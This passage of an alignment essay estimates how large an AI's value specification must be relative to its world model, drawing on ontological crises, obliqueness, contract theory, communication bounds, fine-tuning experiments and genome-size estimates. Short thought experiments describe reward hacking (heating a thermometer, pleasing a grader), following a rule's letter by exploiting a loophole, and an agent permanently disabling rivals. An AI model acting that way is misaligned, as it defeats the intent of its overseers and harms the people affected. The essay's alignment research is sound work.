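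The ratio would stop growing if both lineages ran out of better designs. Shulman's identical probes are in roughly this position, but the Eudaimonians would first have to get through the period of rapid redesign without falling too far behind.

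## The case that the specification must grow with the agent's world

An agent can copy its goal perfectly and still be unable to use it, because the goal may refer to things that no longer appear in the agent's model of the world. Suppose engineers build a machine to keep a room at 20 degrees. They define temperature by the movement of atoms, which the machine treats as tiny solid balls. The machine then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and need not appear in the basic description of the world. The goal is still the same number of bits, but the machine can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy it.

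Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's ontology changes and it has to translate its goal into the new one before it can plan again. Engineers could avoid the problem by never letting the ontology change, but such an agent would not be very powerful. They could also define the goal entirely in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world, not the signal. A machine whose goal was a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could achieve it by heating the thermometer.

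### Translating a goal between two maps of a corridor

De Blanc worked through a small case in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can recognize each end but can't tell the two middle squares apart. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

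To carry the goal over, the agent needs a map that matches each square in the new model to squares in the old one. The match can be uncertain, for example a 50% chance of one old square and a 50% chance of another. The value of a new square is then the average value of the old squares it might match, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc looked for the map that made the two models' behavior match most closely. For example, one can translate a square in the new model into the old model, use the old model to predict what happens if the agent moves right, and translate the prediction back. With a good map, the result is close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc's program scored each candidate map on how far these predictions were off, for both actions, for what the agent would see, and in both directions between the models. It started from random maps and kept making small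 changes that improved the score.

The table below shows the best map from ten runs. The third column gives de Blanc's result, and the last column applies the same map to a different goal, in which the four old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

| New square | Matching old square | Value if only the right end counts | Value if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
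| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the original goal, the answer is that the agent should stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal is slightly distorted. A step near either end is now worth twice as much as a step in the middle, although the agent previously valued every step equally and the new squares are all the same size.

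The map also loses information about the middle of the corridor. If the agent translates the right-end square into the old model and back, it is still certain which square it started from. If it does the same with the middle square, it is only about 28% confident that it started in the middle. Translation preserves a goal about the ends better than a goal about the middle, because the ends look different to the agent.

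Worse errors can happen when two things behave alike but differ in value. A museum robot might value an original painting but not a perfect forgery of it. In the robot's old model, the two look the same and stay where they are, so a map that swaps them predicts everything as well as the correct map does. De Blanc's method uses only the structure of the models, so it could assign the original's value to the forgery.

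The search can also settle on a poor map that no small change improves, so de Blanc ran it several times. The method applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it assumes the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. De Blanc called it ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large ontologies, and hoped others would find something better.

### Goals that suit some minds better than others

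In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor interprets strong orthogonality as a sum of code lengths and uses ontological change to argue against it. More intelligent agents tend to have more accurate ontologies, and the most natural way to write a goal is in terms of an ontology, so intelligence and goals should be correlated. Taylor finds the existing methods of translating goals between ontologies unsatisfying, including de Blanc's, and doubts that a satisfactory one exists. On this account, paperclips are natural to care about at roughly human intelligence and increasingly unnatural to care about above it.

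A goal can take fewer bits to specify if the description reuses parts of how the agent already thinks, but that saving may be lost if the agent replaces those parts. Taylor gives the example of a mind that works by finding analogies between abstract algebraic structures and the world, and whose goal is stated in terms of those structures. In a new mind that works differently, the same goal could need a longer description.

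Taylor calls the alternative to strong orthogonality "obliqueness." On this view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that are independent of it, because some parts of the agent mix the two. One argument for this is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot thinks there is a 1% chance of hitting a child on the short route and gives that outcome a penalty of 1,000. It will make the same choice as a robot that thinks the chance is 2% and sets the penalty at 500, since the expected penalty is 10 in both cases. So an observer can't tell from behaviour alone how much of an agent is goal specification.

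These arguments are better evidence that values change as an agent learns than that their specification gets longer. Taylor also observes that people who think harder about their values tend to notice that things they had treated differently are alike. For example, someone who thinks that surviving means keeping the same atoms may drop that requirement after learning that physics doesn't distinguish between two atoms of the same kind, which makes the value simpler. An agent that found many such symmetries could end up with a shorter specification in a richer ontology.

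### A translation layer for paperclips

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace uses the difficulty of translation to argue that a crude goal such as making paperclips is a handicap for an agent that has to compete and repeatedly improve itself. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and doesn't predict that intelligent systems will be kind.

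To stay a paperclip maximiser, an agent has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent each time its ontology changes. It must also keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it acquired this goal through an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make its motivations more adaptable. Meanwhile, it has to defend itself against rivals that pursue intelligence and general capability directly. The essay calls the necessary link between basic physics and bent wire a "translation layer." This layer hardly matters at human scale, but in intense competition for the universe's resources, an agent that has to maintain it might lose to one that doesn't.

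An obvious reply is Yudkowsky's argument that a paperclip maximiser can follow a long plan, doing science and gathering resources for as long as that is useful. The essay accepts this but argues that it leaves the question of selection open. Besides carrying out one long plan, an agent needs motivations that survive reflection, changes of ontology and surprises.

However, the rival needs a translation layer too. To build a probe, any agent has to connect its physics to concepts such as titanium, rails and fuel tanks, and update those connections whenever its physics changes. If it already maintains a million such concepts, "paperclip" adds one more. A commenter under the essay argued that an agent that wants "more intelligence" also has to specify which kind it wants, because there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, such as learning different kinds of mathematics. The essay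 does not estimate how much larger the paperclip maximiser's translation layer would be, and the difference could be very small.

The difference would be larger for a goal that uses concepts the agent needs for nothing else. A probe has practical reasons to keep an accurate concept of titanium, but it might have no practical use for a concept of grief or consent. An agent with human values would have to maintain these concepts solely because its values depend on them.

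Other commenters questioned whether the essay's argument was relevant to strong orthogonality. One read the thesis as a claim about what someone who deeply understood intelligence could design from scratch, in a universe without competitors. The commenter thought it obvious that competition favours some goals over others, but on that reading this is no objection to the thesis. This is a fair criticism of the essay's title, but a competitive handicap still matters to whether agents can keep their values in practice.

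Another commenter doubted that competition would favour intelligence at all. Ants are very successful without it, and if small agents can copy themselves using almost no resources, competition might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing to control the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

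The essay calls lock-in the crux of the dispute. An agent with a crude goal might need to win only once if it could then permanently disable all its rivals. The essay argues that permanent control would require great intelligence, because the agent would have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats it could not fully model. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the agent would have to give up its goal, since without rivals it could bear the overhead of a large translation layer.

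The essay also lists findings that would count against it. These include increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence.

### New abilities and old rules

A specification can also become inadequate when the agent's concepts stay the same and only its abilities change. Suppose a family tells its household robot never to open anyone's letters. The rule works until the robot gets a scanner that can read a letter through the envelope. The robot's concept of "open" hasn't changed, but it can now read everyone's letters without breaking the rule.

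Until the scanner arrived, opening a letter and reading it nearly always went together, so the family had no reason to say which one they objected to. Now they have to decide and add the answer to their rule. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the term "model splintering" in 2020 for cases in which the features and concepts of one model of the world break down in the move to another. An ontological crisis is a dramatic example, but smaller changes can also separate features that used to occur together.

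Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. Nobody can write a contract that specifies what each party must do in every possible situation, because there are too many situations and the parties can't foresee them all. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract. If an employer asks a worker to carry boxes across a room and there is a vase in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract has no clause about vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

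The written contract can stay short because the worker already knows much of what employers want, and because courts and social norms help fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will need access to a similar outside structure. The robot must still store that knowledge, look it up or ask someone. But if it needs to understand people for its other work, its values may require little additional knowledge.

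How fast the written part grows depends on how new abilities interact. If each ability needs one new clause, the specification grows in proportion to the number of abilities. If each pair of abilities can create a new problem, 10 abilities need up to 45 clauses and 100 need up to 4,950. The family could avoid most of this growth by replacing its rule with a broader one, such as "don't find out what people want to keep private." That rule covers the scanner and many later inventions, so the robot has less to store, but it has to work out what people want to keep private each time it makes a decision. People have long faced the same choice in writing legal codes, and a later section examines how those codes have grown.

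### Agreement about many objectives

The family also has to communicate its wishes to the robot. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves lower limits on how much communication this kind of agreement can require.

Nayebi's model has *N* agents, which may be people or AI systems, and *M* tasks. Each task has its own objective, which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, and they exchange messages to bring their expectations closer together. They agree when, for every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by no more than a tolerance *ε*. The model allows a small probability of failure, *δ*.

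Nayebi proves that in some cases, however cleverly the agents communicate, they must exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*).

Doubling the number of tasks doubles this quantity, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Tightening the tolerance adds much less, because the tolerance appears inside a logarithm.

An earlier version of the proof, Nayebi (2025), gives a minimum of log₂((1 − *δ*)/(2*ε*)) bits per task for each pair of agents in the hard case, where *ε* is the tolerance and *δ* is the failure probability. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.1, that is log₂(0.9/0.02), or about 5.49 bits. Five agents form ten pairs, so ten tasks take at least 549 bits in total.

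| Case | Pairs of agents | Bits per pair and task | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 10 tasks, tolerance 0.01 | 10 | 5.5 | about 549 |
| 20 tasks instead of 10 | 10 | 5.5 | about 1,098 |
| 10 agents instead of 5 | 45 | 5.5 | about 2,471 |
| Tolerance 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 10 | 8.8 | about 881 |

All these totals are tiny. The first is less than 70 bytes, and at the same rate, five agents would need about 146 million tasks before the minimum reached a gigabyte. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only when the number of objectives is enormous. Nayebi considers a case where people need a separate objective for every state of the world. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the world, it has about 10³⁰ possible states, and no group could discuss them all. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and recommends that people agree on a small set of objectives instead.

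The number of states, *D*, can also matter when there are few objectives. Nayebi proves a stronger lower bound for agents that change their beliefs only gradually in response to each message and that first work towards a shared set of starting beliefs. This bound includes a term proportional to *M* × *N*² × *D*, multiplied by how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples, and they differ only about a very rare state, the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with *D*. Nayebi therefore advises developers to concentrate their oversight on situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

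These bounds apply to communication, not storage, and the two can differ greatly. Two copies of the same AI system might store gigabytes of values and need no messages to agree about them. The reverse can also happen, as when two people argue for years over a short rule. A robot that learned most of a family's values before it arrived would need fewer instructions from the family, although someone would still have had to supply that information during its training.

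The basic bound assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, and send honest messages that always arrive intact. Real people and AI systems could find agreement harder. But the proof shows only that some combinations of objectives and beliefs require this much communication, not that human values are among them.

The bound implies that communication rises with the number of separate objectives a growing agent needs. An agent that can do a thousand times as many things may not need a thousand times as many objectives, since a single objective such as "don't injure anyone" can apply to everything it does.

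### Which grows faster

If the specification must grow, the value share depends on whether the exponent *a* is below 1. De Blanc's corridor shows how much this depends on how the agent stores its knowledge.

De Blanc's tables list the chance of moving from every square to every other square under each action. Together with what the agent sees in each square, they form a world model of 65 numbers for the five-square corridor. Giving each square a value takes five more numbers, about 7% of the total. For a corridor of 1,000 squares, the world model takes about two million numbers and the values take 1,000, or 0.05%. The specification is 200 times larger, but its share is smaller because the number of values grows only with the square root of the model's size, so *a* is about 0.5.

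An agent could instead store only three numbers for each square: where a step left leads, where a step right leads, and what the agent sees on that square. The square's value is a fourth number, so values take up 25% of the total however long the corridor is, and *a* is 1. If the agent cares only about the right end, it can store a value for that square alone, which makes *a* close to 0.

For *a* to be above 1, values would have to depend on distinctions that the world model represents more compactly. Suppose an agent predicts 20 independent yes-or-no facts. It needs 20 probabilities, but if the value of each fact depended arbitrarily on all the others, it would need a separate value for each of about a million combinations. An agent with 30 facts would need about a billion. Values this irregular would soon be impossible to store, so any agent that can act on its values must have more regular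 ones.

The work of translation could grow faster than the storage. To score a single map between two corridors of about 1,000 squares, de Blanc's method multiplies large tables together, and each multiplication takes about a billion steps by the standard method. Doubling the length of the corridors makes this eight times as much work, while the tables that describe them become only four times as large. This would hardly matter if the agent changed its ontology once and then made a trillion decisions, but if a more capable agent revised its ontology more and more often, translation could take up a growing share of its computation.

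People who expect values to take up a lasting share of an agent's resources have to show that repairing old goals and filling gaps in old rules takes resources that grow at least as fast as the world model that made the repairs necessary. Showing that repairs are needed is not enough. The same growth in knowledge might also make each repair easier, if the agent's new concepts already contain most of what its values need.

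## The case that knowledge makes values cheaper to specify

A household robot can follow a broad rule such as "don't find out what people want to keep private" only if it understands privacy. A robot with a poor grasp of privacy would also need a list of examples, such as diaries, medical results and the price of a present, but one that understood privacy as well as the family does would not. On the fourth view, the same is true of values in general. A capable agent has to model people to predict them, so it already has concepts such as fairness, harm and consent, and its goal specification only has to refer to them.

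Such a pointer can be very short. If an agent numbers its concepts, 20 bits are enough to pick out one concept among a million and 30 bits one among a billion, so a thousandfold increase in concepts adds only 10 bits. The list of corrections may also shrink as the agent learns, because a better concept of privacy gives fewer wrong answers. If the corrections shrink by more than the pointer grows, the specification gets shorter, and *a* is below 0 for storage.

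This saving depends on the agent having the concepts for other reasons. If the robot learned about privacy only because of the family's rule, the space the concept takes up counts towards the space its values need. A robot that lives with people has to understand them to do its job, but a probe mining an asteroid does not. If the probe deleted its knowledge of people to save space, any goal it had about people would no longer refer to anything.

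### Values as concepts learned from language

Millidge's essay *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives a reason to expect that capable AI systems will have the right concepts. Millidge argues that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language. Children learn the idea of fairness from the people around them, much as they learn the idea of a chair. The brain's reward system then attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts, partly through praise and blame. The resulting values are only loosely connected to innate drives such as hunger.

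Language models also learn by predicting what people write, so on this account they should form similar concepts, which should become more accurate as the models improve. Millidge thinks getting a model to pursue values is harder than getting it to understand them, but he expects this to become easier with capability too, at least up to a point. A small model may have no concept of fairness, so training has to create one, whereas a larger model may only need to learn that fairness earns rewards.

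But a reward doesn't identify the concept it was given for. A model rewarded for an honest answer might learn to value either honesty or pleasing the grader. Millidge also worries that a system far more intelligent than people might think in concepts people can't understand. Training could then attach rewards to the wrong concepts, which would be a kind of ontological crisis.

Millidge says that his account of the brain is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. The argument about language models could hold even if those details are wrong, because it assumes only that a system can't predict human writing well without learning what people value.

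### Pointing to what people would want

A goal specification can also point to an answer that nobody has worked out yet, an approach known as indirect normativity. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrated it with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and wants to help has reason to give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should treat humanity similarly, by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The system would then act on the wishes that converged.

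He preferred this to a list of moral principles because an AI system that followed a list would ignore everything the list left out. Suppose human motivation has 245 components and programmers transfer ten of them perfectly. The system might then protect people from harm at the cost of their liberty, because liberty was one of the other 235. A pointer to what people would want covers all 245 components without programmers having to list them.

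Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states a similar idea in one line, defining the value of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it after an idealized process of reflection. The line can be this short only if the reader already knows what people are and what it means to reflect. Yudkowsky thought it would be hopeless to write his proposal as an ordinary computer program, and assumed that designers would instead teach it to a system that was already generally intelligent.

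### How much a trained model shortens a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested how much a model's existing knowledge shortens the instructions for a new task. They define a task *T* as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring the answers. They then define two lengths:

- C(*T*, *s*) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least *s* on the task.
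- C(*T*, *s* | model) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also use the model's weights.

To get 90% of school maths problems right from scratch, a program would have to include everything it needs to understand English and do arithmetic. With a good model available, it might need to include only a few examples. The difference in length between the shortest program that works from scratch and the shortest one that uses the model is the amount of information the model contains about performing the task at that level.

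These lengths are uncomputable, like Kolmogorov complexity, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that used a model and treated their lengths as upper limits. They built the programs in three ways. Some put a compressed prompt of worked examples, sometimes with an explanation, in front of each question. Others contained compressed training examples and used them to train the model further. The rest contained a small set of weights to add to the model. They used the model to compress the text, since a passage takes fewer bits to store if the model predicts it well. The program's length included the script and its data, but not standard software libraries or the procedure that produced the program.

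The experiments used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The tasks were solving school maths problems, translating English to French, and following instructions that a computer can check, such as "use only lowercase." These tasks test whether a short program can draw out abilities that depend on a lot of knowledge, but none of them measures values.

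Most of the experiments used models that had been pre-trained to predict text but not post-trained to answer questions and follow instructions. On translation, a program of 3,992 bits, or about 500 bytes, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. The Python script accounted for most of those bits. On the instruction task, all three models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 1.25 megabytes.

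Prompts worked best at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths and extra weights at the longest. A program typically had to be megabytes or gigabytes long to get the best possible score from a pre-trained model. After post-training, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, brought almost no improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte was enough for high performance after post-training.

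That figure leaves out the information that post-training added to the model. Olmo3's developers used about 45 billion tokens of text (roughly 180 gigabytes) for post-training, including training data for the same maths and instruction tests. An agent trained to be fair might likewise need only a one-word reminder, but some of its weights would still store what it had learned about acting fairly.

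The results also depend on the score required. A 151-kilobyte program got 78.4% of the maths problems right with the largest model, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that a program may need considerably more information to get close to the maximum. This matters for values because an agent that judged 78% of harmful plans correctly would be dangerous. The experiments show that a few hundred bytes can bring a model much closer to a good score, but they don't show how many more bytes an agent would need to avoid rare and serious mistakes.

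### Whether larger models need shorter programs

If knowledge makes values easier to specify, larger models should need shorter programs to reach the same score. The maths results fit this prediction.

| Pre-trained model | Program length | Maths problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | about 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% (its best) |
| 7 billion parameters | about 625 kilobytes | 67.6% (its best) |
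| 32 billion parameters | about 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | about 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter model's best score using less than a thousandth as many bits. These two models are from the same family, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the smallest model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues draw no conclusion about model size, and three models are too few to estimate an exponent.

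Earlier research found the same pattern in more models. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured how few numbers they could adjust and still get 90% of the performance of full training. They used a fixed random rule to spread each adjustment across all of a model's weights. To teach the language model RoBERTa to recognise when two sentences meant the same thing, they needed 896 numbers for the base version but only 207 for the large version. Across a wide range of models, those with more parameters generally needed fewer adjustments. The researchers also trained one model from scratch and tested it along the way. The number it needed fell steadily as pre-training continued, although pre-training did not include the tested tasks.

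Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They adjusted just 13 numbers (26 bytes) to train a model with about 7.6 billion parameters to solve maths problems. The model then scored about 91% on school maths. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports two scores for the model before this training, 76% and 88%.

Their averages over six maths tests give a clearer comparison between sizes. Adjusting 13 numbers gave the 7.6-billion-parameter model about 66% of the improvement it got from full training, while adjusting 16 numbers gave a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family only about 29%. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer adjusted numbers, in absolute terms, to reach 95% of their best performance. If values behaved like maths problems, *a* would be below 0 for storage.

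There are reasons to doubt that they do. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have known how to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They also note that models in this family may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Models in the Llama family needed roughly ten times as many adjustments.

The 13 numbers worked well only with reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for each correct answer. When the model copied worked solutions instead, it reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues think this is because a reward reflects what matters for the task, while a worked solution also contains many irrelevant details that the model tries to learn. Many moral questions lack the answer key that maths problems have, so it may take more information to show a model what people value.

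### Whether human values have few dimensions

The 2026 essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that AI systems can learn human values only if those values depend on a few underlying quantities. It suggests that evolution compressed human motivation in this way, so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour.

The essay considers an AI system that learns what people value by watching them act. It uses a formula from the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for a number of demonstrations that is enough:

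*m* ≥ 2*k* / (*ε*²(1 − *γ*)²) × ln(2*k*/*δ*)

Here *k* is the number of features that people's values depend on, and *γ* sets how far ahead they plan. The essay sets the error *ε* at 0.1 and the probability of failure *δ* at 0.05, which gives these results:

| How far ahead people plan | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (*γ* = 0.9) | 1.2 million demonstrations | 210 million |
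| About 100 steps (*γ* = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that learning would be hopeless if it took at least 20 billion demonstrations, but might be possible with about 200 times fewer. However, the formula shows only that 21 billion would be enough, not that fewer would fail. It also assumes that the system already knows which features might matter and only has to learn how much weight people give to each, so it leaves out the work of acquiring the concepts in the first place.

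The essay also proposes a test in which researchers ask people to choose between pairs of options and use those choices to predict further ones. If values depend on about ten features, the predictions should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons.

Other evidence comes from inside language models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a concept can correspond to a direction, which is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. The essay cites an experiment in which four directions reproduced nearly the full effect of training a model on human preferences. A commenter added that models trained to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler, and that one or a few directions often control all of this behaviour. The commenter inferred that a very small part of the model underlies its understanding of morality.

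Another commenter replied that a direction only marks how good something is, according to an understanding the model already has, and does not describe goodness itself. A model probably also has just one or a few directions for "elephant," but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number.

The first commenter accepted much of this and suggested that the understanding lies in the weights that connect the direction to everything else the model encodes. The model's total size is still an upper limit on the size of that understanding. A model with 8 billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a decent approximation of goodness must take up less than that, since the model also stores much else. The commenter wanted to know what fraction of a model's weights deal with a given concept, which would measure how much storage the concept takes more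 directly than the number of directions does.

The elephant reply is a good objection to the claim that human values are simple, but it fits the fourth view well. If a model already represents goodness in order to predict people, it may need to add only a single direction to pursue it. The conditional complexity of goodness given the model could then be a few bytes, even if a standalone description would take gigabytes.

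The same critic doubted that a small genetic bottleneck would make values simple, because people also learn their values from a lifetime of complicated experience. The next section covers what the size of the genome can show about this.

### Saving storage by using more computation

A short pointer may take a lot of computation to follow. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky describes a person's morality as a compact specification that unfolds into a huge number of judgements. He compares it to a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, with six states and two symbols. Its instructions fit into fewer than 60 bits, but the number of ones it writes before stopping has 1,440 digits. No physical computer could run it step by step to the end.

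The critic in the dispute about low-dimensional values similarly argued that, with unlimited computation, a few bits would be enough to specify human values, because an agent could start from the laws of physics and simulate everything that led to human beings. Arbital's program that simulates evolution until it finds a species like humanity would work in much the same way.

Indirect specifications have a milder form of this problem. To follow Yudkowsky's proposal exactly, an AI system would have to predict how billions of people would change as they learned more and talked to each other. Yudkowsky thought such predictions were probably intractable for both individuals and societies, so he wanted the system to estimate its uncertainty and to stop or ask a programmer when it became too uncertain. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gave what Christiano believed was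 the first precise definition of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. The definition amounts to a program that would compute an outcome's value if someone could run it for an extremely long time. An AI system would have to guess the program's result without running it, and might not be able to.

A pointer to a concept that the agent already uses takes far less computation, because the agent doesn't have to simulate anyone's reflection. A language model, for example, can judge whether a plan is fair by reading it and producing an answer. But the computation needed for each judgement then depends on the size of the model. Suppose an agent uses one in every hundred runs of its model to check whether a plan is acceptable. If it switches to a model that takes a thousand times as much computation to run, each check also takes a thousand times as much, and the value share stays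 at 1%. For computation per decision, *a* is therefore 1, even if the pointer has become shorter.

The agent could use a smaller model for these checks, but that model may represent fairness less accurately and might need a longer list of corrections. The agent could also store its answers or train a policy on them, the kind of saving that *Orthogonality is expensive* describes, but that would use up some of the storage the pointer saved.

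## How many bits human values take up

A pointer to "fairness" is short only because the agent already has the concept. An agent without a trained model of people would need a self-contained specification, and the argument that values become negligible depends on that specification being small. Shulman guessed that it would take up about a gigabyte in an exabyte probe.

Arbital's article on the complexity of value gives a reason to expect a long specification. It quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The list takes up less than a kilobyte, but it doesn't explain what the words cover. In the article's example, programmers try to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI system. The system first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning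 programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each time, the programmers have to add a requirement that their earlier answers didn't imply, such as that friendships should be with real people.

There might still be a simple principle behind the whole list. Arbital argues against this by counting. There are so few 990-byte programs that they can produce only about one in a trillion trillion of the possible 1,000-byte strings, so a string picked at random almost certainly can't be compressed to 990 bytes. But evolution and culture produced human values, so they aren't a random string and may have a lot of regularity. The argument is a good reason to distrust any particular one-line theory of value, but we can't use it to work out how long the full description is.

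### What the genome can hold

DNA gives one upper limit. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four types, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Each person has two copies of the genome, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. Roger Dearnaley, in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, argues that an agent with unlimited computing power could start from the human genome, simulate human societies and study them until it knew what people value. The agent would also need some facts about biochemistry and the Earth's climate, and the genomes of enough crops to feed the simulated people. Dearnaley puts the total at around 10 gigabytes.

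Human values may take up fewer bits than the genome because much of the genome has little to do with them. In *How Much Information is in DNA?*, Dynomight (2025) guesses that a person could have the same appearance and abilities without 75% to 98% of their DNA. Dynomight puts the remaining DNA at 60 to 750 megabytes for both copies of the genome, but the calculation counts the two bits per base pair twice, so the range should be 30 to 375 megabytes. Some of that DNA contains instructions for livers and bones. Dearnaley thinks the genome-based limit could be ten or even a hundred times too high.

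This estimate may also be too low, because DNA contains nothing about copyright, religious holidays or what one person has promised another. A simulation that started from DNA would not reproduce the culture and history these come from. It would also need an enormous amount of computation, so a realistic agent would need a longer description that it could use without simulating anyone.

### From innate drives to learned values

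The genome also can't contain most human values in a form that anyone could read off. Alex Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will learn a concept of trees during training, but the engineer can't know beforehand where or how the network will encode it. The human cortex probably also starts out random, so the genome can't include a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death and makes them afraid. It can include a circuit that responds to signals from the eye, because those always arrive by the same route.

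Turner doubted that concepts end up in similar enough places in everyone's brain for the genome to specify their location, since people born blind develop very different functional areas yet still care about other people. A commenter objected that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from older brain circuits, which would automatically link its concepts to innate drives. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a physical fear response. Turner thought some of this probably happens but knew of no good evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

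According to Turner, the genome specifies fairly simple drives and a learning process that turns them into values. Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, similarly divides the brain into a steering subsystem, which contains innate drives, and a larger part that learns from scratch. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem and makes up less than 10% of the brain. A goal such as getting out of debt needs both parts, because the steering subsystem has no concept of debt.

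Byrnes has guessed, with low confidence, that fairly complete pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines, and certainly not millions. 5,000 lines of 50 characters would take up 250 kilobytes, about 1/3,000 the size of the human genome. This estimate leaves out the brainstem, and working code would be longer than pseudocode.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) suggests that innate drives are complicated compared with the rest of the brain's design. Maps of the mouse brain show thousands of distinct cell populations, with the most variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex consists largely of repeated copies of the same cell types, so it can grow a great deal with little extra information in the genome, whereas each new drive or reflex needs its own specialised circuit. If this is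 right, drives could take up a large share of the brain's design but a small share of the finished brain. Evolution may also have added very little to the specification of human drives when it doubled the size of the human cortex relative to the chimpanzee's.

But a short description of the drives doesn't imply a short description of the values people learn. Suppose two children are born with the same desire for approval, but one grows up in a monastery and learns to value humility, while the other grows up in a family of traders and learns to value a good bargain. Their drives can't account for the difference, so a description of their adult values has to include some information from their upbringing. This is a strong objection, raised by the critic in the dispute about low-dimensional values. It means the 250-kilobyte estimate covers what human values start from and leaves out what people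 learn later.

### Textbooks, zoos and parents

Dearnaley's main estimate avoids biology and asks how much people have to read to look after others reasonably well.

| Comparison | Material | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a child | What parents learn from books, relatives and experience | 100 megabytes |
| Keeping a zoo animal | 20 books of 1,000 pages on zookeeping and veterinary medicine | 100 megabytes, or 1 gigabyte with many pictures |
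| Understanding people thoroughly | 100 books of 1,000 pages on each of 100 subjects, such as medicine and sociology | 100 gigabytes, or 1 terabyte with many pictures |

The parenting estimate is the least direct. A handful of good parenting books contains about 10 megabytes and can make a noticeable difference, so Dearnaley guesses that what parents know totals about ten times as much. The comparisons give a range of 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes.

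Dearnaley's range estimates how much an AI system would need at the start to keep people alive and go on learning what they value. He suspects that a final, usable model of human values might be "truly vast." The lower end also leaves out the size of a language model, which Dearnaley gives the AI system because parents have brains that are good at predicting other people. This makes 100 megabytes closer to a conditional complexity than to the length of a standalone description.

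The upper end of the range is too high because it counts whole libraries of medicine and ecology as part of human values. An agent that treats patients needs to know medicine whether its goal is to cure them or only to earn fees.

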